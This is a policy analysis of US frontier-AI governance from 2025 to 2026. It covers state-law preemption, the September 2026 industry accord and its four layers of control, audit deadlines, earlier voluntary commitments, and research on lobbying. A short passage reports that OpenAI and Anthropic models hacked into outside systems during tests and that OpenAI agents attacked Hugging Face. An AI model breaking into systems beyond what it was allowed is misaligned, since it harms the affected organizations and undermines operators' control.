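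The order itself does not cancel any state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. One likely argument is that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates models sold nationwide. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the pork came from other states.

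The White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI, but to let them protect children and decide how their own agencies use the technology. Thezvi favors nearly the reverse. He could accept federal law overriding state law on ordinary matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but wants states to remain free to regulate frontier models.

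Anthropic has moved further from OpenAI and Google on this question. In July 2025 it opposed blocking state laws while Congress failed to act, which left open whether it would accept an override once a federal law existed. In the November 2026 essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The limit to most areas leaves him some room to negotiate. OpenAI does not object to every state law on AI, since it supported the Illinois bill, and a company can consistently want both a national standard and a favourable state law in the meantime.

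A federal override could also limit liability without mentioning it. Because tort law is mostly state law, a broadly worded ban on state regulation of AI might let a developer argue that the ban blocks an injured person's lawsuit. Congress can prevent this by stating that the ban doesn't apply to ordinary tort claims. Bessent's promise to keep developers liable therefore depends partly on the wording of any override the White House supports.

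By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws survive. With Democrats in control from January, the next bill may be closer to Anthropic's position than to what OpenAI and Google requested in 2025, although Trump could veto it.

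## The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Bessent urged Congress not to free AI companies from liability, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and report to their boards. The published text contains no liability limits, antitrust waiver or override of state laws, and it gives the government no new power over the companies.

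### Who wrote it and who attended

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House. They discussed concerns about AI regulation while sitting next to each other at the state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the major AI companies could accept before they next met Trump. Zuckerberg sent a draft to the other executives, and Huang helped win their support.

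According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the story to Politico and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The sources are all unnamed and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the two news organizations agree on the main points.

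The accord went from a dinner conversation to the president's signature in less than ten days. In August Zuckerberg had objected to the Treasury-backed plan for a regulator, and the agreement he drafted a month later did not include one. Outsiders had no chance to comment on the draft.

Trump and the executives agreed on the text over lunch. The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI. Vance, Bessent and Johnson also attended, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

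Several guests did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella; Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos; Lisa Su of AMD; and two Palantir executives (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* also lists the heads of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and Broadcom, a chip designer. Microsoft and Amazon train their own AI models, so the accord does not cover every large American developer.

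### The four layers of control

The conservative Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording. The signatories accept that every company must develop its technology safely and in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". They set out four layers of controls for companies "training and deploying frontier models". Unlike the FRONTIER Act and Hassabis's proposal, the accord does not define a frontier model, so each company can decide which of its models count.

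The first layer is internal controls. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend, during training and deployment. The companies named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during tests that summer, and some of the affected organizations never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

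The signatories did not say how thorough the monitoring must be or which results would make a model too dangerous to release. Companies must fix any "issues", but they decide what counts as an issue, and no reported clause requires them to delay a launch. The promise on hacking is much firmer, because a single intrusion could break it, but "unintended" is ambiguous when an agent breaks into a system to reach a goal its operator set.

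The second layer is an internal team, which checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems. The signatories did not say how large the team should be, whether it must be separate from the staff who build models, or whether it can stop a release. Those details matter because a company can ignore its own experts. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

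The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, a weak control could pass if it worked as designed. Either kind of assessor satisfies the accord, although an evaluator who tested the model itself might find a danger that an auditor of the company's procedures would miss.

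Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, and the signatories set no public rules on how much access the auditor gets or what other business it may do with the company. Congress passed stricter rules for financial audits in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. A listed company's independent directors must hire its auditor, the auditor may not sell the company certain other services, and a public oversight board inspects audit firms. States may provide some public checking of AI auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the audit clause with new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

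The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories did not define "independent". At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors, including those who oversee safety work.

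Companies do not have to publish their audit results, PYMNTS notes, and no reported clause requires them to send the results to the testing centre or any other part of the government, so they can go no further than the board committee.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Crowell & Moring interprets this as stopping short of supporting legislation now.

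### Whether anyone can enforce it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", while Johnson described it as voluntary (The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Johnson's description is legally accurate. The accord is not a statute, regulation or executive order, and it is probably not a contract, because the government promised nothing in return and many of the terms are too vague for a court to apply. A company can therefore leave without penalty.

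Laws other than the accord still apply to what the companies' models do. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, Duball reports. The plaintiffs rely on a state law against computer intrusion and argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense.

When asked how the government would deal with harmful uses of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, which has the clearest power to act on a broken public promise. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. To prove a violation, the FTC must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions.

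The FTC has applied this law to voluntary codes before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The agency also alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising group's voluntary privacy code. In January 2024 FTC staff warned that companies selling access to AI models could violate the law by breaking their privacy promises to customers.

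The signatories' own words would help the FTC show that the accord mattered to consumers. They promised to build trust with customers, and Zuckerberg wrote after the signing that the commitments should give people "more confidence" in the labs' technology. But the promise of "robust" controls is too vague to support much of a case, and a company can fail to keep a promise it made in good faith. The FTC would have better prospects if a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, or said it was complying when its own staff had told it otherwise. An agent's break-in would fall somewhere between these cases, and the FTC would probably need evidence that the company had no reasonable basis for promising to prevent one, such as internal warnings that it had ignored.

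Even a successful case would have limited effect at first, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC could seek Google's 2012 payment because the company was already under an order from the previous year. Politics could also deter the agency. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, and a lawsuit would accuse a company of breaking an agreement that the president signed and praised. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws without consulting the White House.

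Investors can also sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud. They must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important and that they lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss claims based on general statements of values. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which it considered aspirational. Suits over more specific statements about safety have fared better. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, a judge let investors in the mine's owner, Massey Energy, sue over its statements about its safety record.

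Companies selling shares to the public for the first time face a stricter rule, under which investors can sue them over an important false statement in their offering documents without proving intent. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had prepared a prospectus that warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. The warning may protect Anthropic against investors who say they did not know the risks, but not against investors who sue over a false claim about having an auditor.

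A signatory therefore takes a greater legal risk by falsely claiming to comply with the accord than by quietly doing the minimum. That gives companies a reason to reveal little about their controls, so it matters more that they have no duty to publish.

### The 2023 commitments

The accord's predecessor was a set of eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the Biden White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments.

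The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Internal and external testing for misuse, societal and national security risks | Monitoring during training and deployment for cyber, biological, chemical and similar threats |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Meetings among the companies to set standards |
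| Protecting unreleased model weights | Investment against theft and insider threats | No equivalent reported |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Incentives to find and report them | No equivalent reported |
| AI-generated audio and images | Watermarks or other ways for users to identify them | No equivalent reported |
| Public reporting | Reports on each major model's abilities, limits and risks | No equivalent reported |
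| Societal risks | Priority for research on bias, discrimination and privacy | No equivalent reported |
| Public benefit | Use of AI on major social problems | No equivalent reported |
| Hacking by models | Testing of cyber abilities | Promise to prevent unintended hacking |
| Internal oversight | General promise to empower trust and safety teams | Team to check that controls work |
| Outside audit of controls | None | Auditor or evaluator chosen by the company |
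| Board oversight | None | Independent committee |

The 2023 commitments covered more subjects and gave the public more information than the 2026 accord, which focused more on how the companies would check their own work. The new audits address a weakness in the 2023 commitments, which included no procedure for checking whether companies had kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each of the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Secrecy may explain part of that result, since a company with excellent security has reasons not to describe it, but outsiders could not tell which companies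 protected their weights.

Heikkilä reached a similar judgment in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). She found better testing and progress on watermarks, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Critics considered the delay a breach of the public reporting commitment, while Google held that an experimental release did not yet need the report.

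This record suggests that companies keep voluntary commitments unevenly, and do better on work that also helps their products. It does not show how they would behave with an auditor, because the 2023 scheme had none. The companies said they intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. No federal regulation has done so, and no reported clause of the accord withdraws the commitments.

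### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. On 3 December officials from the Super Intelligence Force met representatives of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and the other five signatories to set one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". According to the White House statement, which CNA quotes, the companies agreed to these dates:

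- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The wording is weakest for the board review, which is stated only as an aim. Under the timetable, companies must also hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the audits. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same statement, the signatories stressed that standards for auditing the controls still had to be developed. An auditor hired in December may therefore help write the standards it will later apply, or may have to use the company's own.

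The signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, TNOnline reports. Microsoft helped found the Forum, so it may influence standards for an accord it did not sign. Like the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, the Forum does not answer to a federal agency. Crowell & Moring warns that competitors meeting regularly to set standards could raise antitrust concerns.

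The deadlines make part of the accord easier to check. By early January, reporters and lawmakers will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. They will have a harder time finding out whether the auditor got full access or what it found.

### The dispute over self-policing

Defenders of the accord argue that companies understand their models better than officials do and can act sooner. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to examine models because they were so complex. Johnson said that technological progress had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance also stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

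The timetable partly supports the argument about speed. The companies went from signing to agreed deadlines in about nine weeks, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had not passed by then. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg presented it as a start that the whole industry could accept.

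Critics object that companies face no penalty for breaking these promises. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the harms of AI requires "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. In his view, the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. A company that fears losing customers to a faster rival can interpret its promises narrowly, and the accord gives competitors no way to find out.

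Developers' expertise, which the defenders cite, is a good reason to let them help design tests, but not a reason to let them choose the auditor and keep the results. The companies could answer much of the criticism without a new law by publishing a summary of each audit, with sensitive security details removed, and showing the full version to the testing centre, which already handles confidential results.

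Bank supervisors already use their powers to make banks deal with risks from AI. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS. It supervises those banks directly and can order them to change their practices. By contrast, the officials who agreed the December deadlines with the AI companies cannot use the accord to enforce them.

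## How far lobbying explains the outcomes

The accord comes closest of any federal AI scheme since 2025 to being the work of one company, because Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it. But the administration already preferred voluntary promises to regulation, so it might have accepted a similar text from someone else. It is similarly unclear whether lobbying changed the outcome of most of the other decisions that AI companies have lobbied on.

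### Why a match proves little

When a company gets what it asked for, it may have persuaded officials, or they may already have wanted the same thing. The company may also have worked out what officials wanted before making its request. When dozens of organisations ask for the same thing, as they did on energy for data centres, nobody can tell whose letter influenced the decision.

Comparing companies' requests with policy is even less useful when rivals ask for opposite things. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied the comments on the Action Plan a month before the plan came out. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068. Nearly every company wanted American leadership in AI and light regulation, but they disagreed on much else. For example, Anthropic asked for export restrictions on some model weights, while Meta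 argued that restrictions on open weights would help China. Whether or not the government restricts exports of weights, its policy will match one company's request.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, is even harder to prove. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that showing a rule matches one group's preferences does not establish capture. A researcher also has to show that the industry caused the match and that a different rule would have been better for the public.

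Companies can also influence officials without making a request that can be compared with the outcome. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and looked for industry's ideas of the public interest in the assumptions speakers took for granted. Executive branch officials have their own assumptions. Trump called off the May signing because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, and an official who sees AI as a race will see any delay as harmful even before a lobbyist calls. OpenAI and others have promoted that view for years, but Trump also has his own reasons for holding it.

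### What researchers found in other industries

Researchers have learned more about lobbying on binding rules, because the government keeps the drafts and logs some of the meetings. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examines 1,526 final rules that the White House budget office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups lobbied the office on 126 of them. For 119 of these, the paper compares the text an agency sent for review with the text it later published, using software that measured how much of the wording differed and ignored small changes in punctuation, format and order. On average, 18% of a rule changed during the review, though half of the rules changed by 11% or less.

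Rules changed more when more groups lobbied. Each additional group was associated with 0.6 percentage points more changed text, five additional lobbying firms with about 10 points more, and each additional meeting attended only by industry groups with 2.3 points more. In one case, drug industry groups lobbied on a rule that affected an asthma medicine, and one of them asked for a later effective date. No public interest group lobbied on the rule, and the published version gave the medicine another year.

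Haeder and Yackee's estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was higher, at about 5 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study is therefore better evidence that industry lobbying is correlated with rule changes than that public interest groups have no effect. The researchers controlled for a rule's length, its economic importance and the agency that wrote it, and corrected for the possibility that groups choose unusual rules to lobby on, but they still caution that the link "may or may not be causal". The percentages also do not show whether a rule changed in the direction the lobbyists wanted.

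In an earlier count of the same kind of meeting, 65% of participants represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups (Center for Progressive Reform, *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*). Rules discussed in these meetings were 29% more likely to change. That difference is weaker evidence, because a controversial rule may attract both meetings and changes.

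Research is mixed on whether written comments change rules. *Participatory Inequality* (2024), by a team that includes Carpenter and Yackee, analysed more than 260,000 comments on draft rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. It found that wealthier organisations commented more often and were more successful in changing the text. But Tran and colleagues also cite computational studies that found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what the final rules contained.

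Another method uses share prices, assuming that investors quickly work out which firms a new rule helps. In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, Libgober (2020) measured how firms' shares moved in the hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. Firms that had met officials or sent comments gained tens of billions of dollars more than expected, and meetings were associated with larger gains than comments. When he compared firms with their most similar competitors, only meetings were still associated with a gain. *Lobbying with Lawyers*, a related study of banks that commented on the Federal Reserve's rules, estimated their excess returns at $7 billion.

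Share prices would be less useful for studying AI lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the government restricted their models in June 2026. Nvidia is publicly traded, but its shares would probably rise on news of new sales to China whether or not Huang had lobbied for them. Researchers also cannot compare drafts if the White House withholds them, and no public log records who discussed an executive order. Libgober's results are still a reason to take private meetings seriously, since AI companies have won their most visible concessions through meetings and calls rather than written comments.

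### What researchers have found about AI

Studies of AI lobbying describe how companies try to influence policy, but they have not measured how often companies succeed. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which issues officials take up), thirteen advocacy, ten influence over academic research, nine information management, and seven the media. Seven thought that officials defer to the industry's status. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

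The 17 experts' answers are a useful guide to where to look for company influence. But experts can believe that companies set the agenda without knowing whether a particular decision would have been different without lobbying. They also spoke before Trump returned to office, when the White House had a different attitude to AI rules.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by a team led by Abeba Birhane, found many examples of large political donations and of public officials who owned shares in companies the government regulates. Its subtitle refers to "industry interference and government complicity", but the researchers said they "cannot draw a causal relationship" from attempts at capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

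Tran and colleagues could not test influence either, partly because many of the 40 AI proposals they studied never led to a regulation. They did find that, in submissions of equal length, trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did. This suggests a possible division of labour within industry, and an agency may learn more about an industry's legal views from its trade association than from the association's members.

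### Requests and results in five AI decisions

For AI policy, the available method is therefore the weakest one, comparing what companies wanted with what happened. The table does this for five decisions and gives a rival explanation for each result. Much of its information about private requests comes from unnamed sources.

| Decision | What companies asked for | What happened | Rival explanation |
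|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | OpenAI and Google wanted faster permits, federal testing, an override of state laws, liability limits and free training on copyrighted work | Faster permits and testing; funding pressure on states but no override; no liability limits; nothing on copyright | Trump already wanted more energy and fewer rules, and many other groups made similar requests |
| June order, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI favoured a voluntary review; some industry officials wanted it to last 14 days; Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the May draft | Trump called off the May signing, then signed an order for a voluntary review of up to 30 days instead of 90 | Trump worried about China; the testing centre may have been too small for long reviews |
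| Export controls, 2025–2026 | Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China; Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and, in June 2026, its own models back | Nvidia could sell the H200; Mythos and Fable were offline for 18 days; Commerce closed a loophole on overseas data centres | Trade policy towards China for the chips; fear of foreign military intelligence for the models |
| Standards body, 2026 | Hassabis wanted an industry-funded tester; Zuckerberg wanted light-touch appointees; Huang reportedly opposed the Treasury-backed plan | The draft order stalled, and no body existed by early December | Too little support inside the administration |
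| Accord, September 2026 | Zuckerberg drafted voluntary commitments, and Huang helped win support for them | Six companies signed; each chooses its own auditor and faces no penalty | The administration preferred cooperation to regulation, and Congress had not agreed on a law |

Simple capture does not explain the outcomes in the table, because companies lost too often. Developers got neither the copyright exemption nor the liability limits that OpenAI and Google sought in 2025, and in September 2026 Bessent urged Congress not to shield the labs from lawsuits. The export controls on Mythos and Fable are the strongest evidence against the view that companies run the policy, since Commerce imposed them in a quarter when Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia did.

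Companies also won some important points. When they disagreed with one another, the side that wanted less government supervision usually did better. Trump shortened the review, the Treasury-backed regulator stalled, and the accord contained no penalties. These outcomes are close to what the experts in the 2024 interviews feared. But Trump's administration was already reluctant to regulate, so the results would look much the same if officials had ignored the companies and followed their own views.

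The effect of lobbying is easier to see in cases where a company and the White House wanted different things. The administration restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, soon after Anthropic had asked for controls, but reversed the restriction in July. Anthropic also could not prevent the shutdown of its Mythos and Fable models, which officials wanted offline, though its access to Bessent and Wiles probably helped to bring them back. Lobbying seems to have mattered more when officials disagreed among themselves, since a call to the president can then help one side win. Security officials wanted a longer review than Sacks and his allies did, and the Treasury wanted a standards body that others in the administration doubted.

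The cancelled signing is the best evidence that private calls changed a decision, because Trump reportedly heard from opponents less than a day before he called it off. The planned absence of several chief executives may also have contributed. Comparing the drafts, as Haeder and Yackee did with rules, shows that the calls had a limited effect. The callers may have won a twelve-day delay and a shorter review, but they did not stop the order or change its basic design.

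Five decisions are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample, because reporters notice fights that involve famous executives. If a company's engineer persuaded a NIST scientist to drop a technical definition, that decision would not appear in the table.

### Whether officials need the industry's knowledge

Defenders of close ties between companies and officials point out that the companies know most about the technology. In *Debatable*, an April Semafor feature on how Congress should regulate AI (Chalfant 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said governments "often don't know what questions to ask". He argued that companies have distinct knowledge of what models can do and how well the tests work, and that rules written without that knowledge could fail or cause harm. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group affiliated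 with an industry-backed political fund, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance.

The export controls support part of this argument. Commerce could switch the models off in an afternoon, but restoring them safely was a technical problem. Anthropic, whose engineers understood the models better than anyone at Commerce, added safeguards before the department lifted the controls. Any testing body would also need developers' help to access unreleased systems and make its tests work.

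Technical knowledge explains much less about the other decisions. Sacks's reported warnings about China and compulsion were political arguments, and so was Zuckerberg's request for light-touch appointees. Understanding models or chips gives an executive no special authority on such questions. The government also had its own technical knowledge at the testing centre, but made little use of it when it restricted Anthropic's models.

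Companies are also partly responsible for the government's ignorance. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, points out that technology companies restrict access to the data that officials need. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes officials who recognise their own ignorance and turn for help to dominant companies that have an interest in the answer. Companies could use public comments to support their claims with evidence anyone can check, but Tran and colleagues found that businesses do this less than universities and civil society groups. Companies may know things that no published source contains, in which case officials have to take their word for it or test the claims themselves.

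### Whether companies should write the rules

In the same Semafor exchange, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, said that AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". He still wants the government to collect as much information from them as it can. Chilukuri agrees that companies should supply facts and concedes that campaign money and the movement of staff between government and industry have damaged public trust. The two disagree mainly over how far companies should shape the rules.

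Hauser's case is strongest on the accord. The companies wrote their own promises and left each signatory largely free to interpret them. The framework under the June order is similar, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent back joint edits that their smaller competitors never saw. But company authorship may not be the main reason the terms are weak. The Biden White House negotiated the 2023 commitments with developers, and those included no outside audits of companies' controls. A government that will not impose duties is likely to get weak promises no matter who writes them.

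Critics applied the same argument to the Action Plan. More than 90 labour, consumer and environmental groups backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the White House released its own. AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation* quotes the institute's directors calling the official plan "written by Big Tech interests". That is an exaggeration, because the companies lost on copyright and liability. According to IAPP's *AI in every home*, the administration went further than commenters had suggested on permits for data centres, partly by proposing to cut environmental regulations. Officials were probably acting on their own views there.

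Keeping companies away from the drafting would not remove the risk of capture, because someone would still have to enforce the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could itself be captured, even if no one acted corruptly. The paper also expects pressure from lawyers, teachers, media companies and health care providers, because AI threatens their income. A regulator might then protect those groups from competition instead of protecting the public from dangerous models. This risk is a better reason to design a regulator carefully than to leave the work to the companies, which have a more direct interest in the result.

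### What disclosure reforms could change

The cheapest reform would be a public log of contacts between officials and outsiders on AI policy. Financial agencies, including the Treasury, kept such logs after the Dodd-Frank Act. *Don't 'Screw Joe the Plummer'*, a study of the Volcker rule on banks' trading and investments, used five agencies' logs to examine what happened before officials proposed the rule, a stage researchers usually cannot see.

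In the logs, the 20 biggest banks and banking associations had 1,298 meetings with the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the derivatives regulator over two years, while groups that wanted stricter rules had 242, according to Common Dreams (2012). Goldman Sachs appeared 181 times in the records that Sunlight Foundation's *Big banks dominate Dodd-Frank meetings with regulators* (2012) analysed. The most active consumer group had 34 meetings.

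Publishing logs of the meetings did not make access more equal, and the gap widened in the second year, partly because officials had finished work on the new consumer protection bureau, which had drawn in many of the reform groups. But the logs let outsiders see whom officials were hearing from in time to object. An AI log would need to cover executive orders and voluntary schemes as well as rules, and to name chief executives as well as registered lobbyists. It would be most useful if officials also published any draft they showed to a company, so that researchers could compare versions and competitors could respond. The Treasury could probably start such a log without a new law, though it would still miss calls that officials chose not to record.

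Congress could also widen the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of a covered official to include the career scientists who test models and the specialists who draft export rules. This alone would reveal little, because few engineers or chief executives spend the 20% of their time on lobbying needed to count as lobbyists. Congress would have to lower that threshold or require reports of individual contacts. It would also have to end the option to use the tax code's definition, or Nvidia could go on using that definition, which covers fewer officials. A broad definition could discourage engineers from giving frank technical briefings, so Congress might exempt test results and other facts but still cover arguments about policy.

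More money for public testing would help address the expertise problem. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government, and Chilukuri also wants to narrow the expertise gap. A well-funded testing centre could check developers' claims before officials relied on them. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger centre, so this is one of the few reforms that both companies and their critics support. But more money would not give the centre a right to examine any model, or prevent the White House from halting publication, as happened in June. Congress would need to provide for access and publication in the same law.

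Birhane's team draws stricter remedies from experience with the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including a separation between public and private interests and binding rules for dealings between officials and companies. Rules on conflicts of interest would be easy to adapt to AI, and could limit waivers like the ones Sacks received or bar companies with business before the government from giving to a president's building projects. Full separation would be harder to copy, because health officials can measure the harm of smoking without a cigarette maker's cooperation, but nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it.
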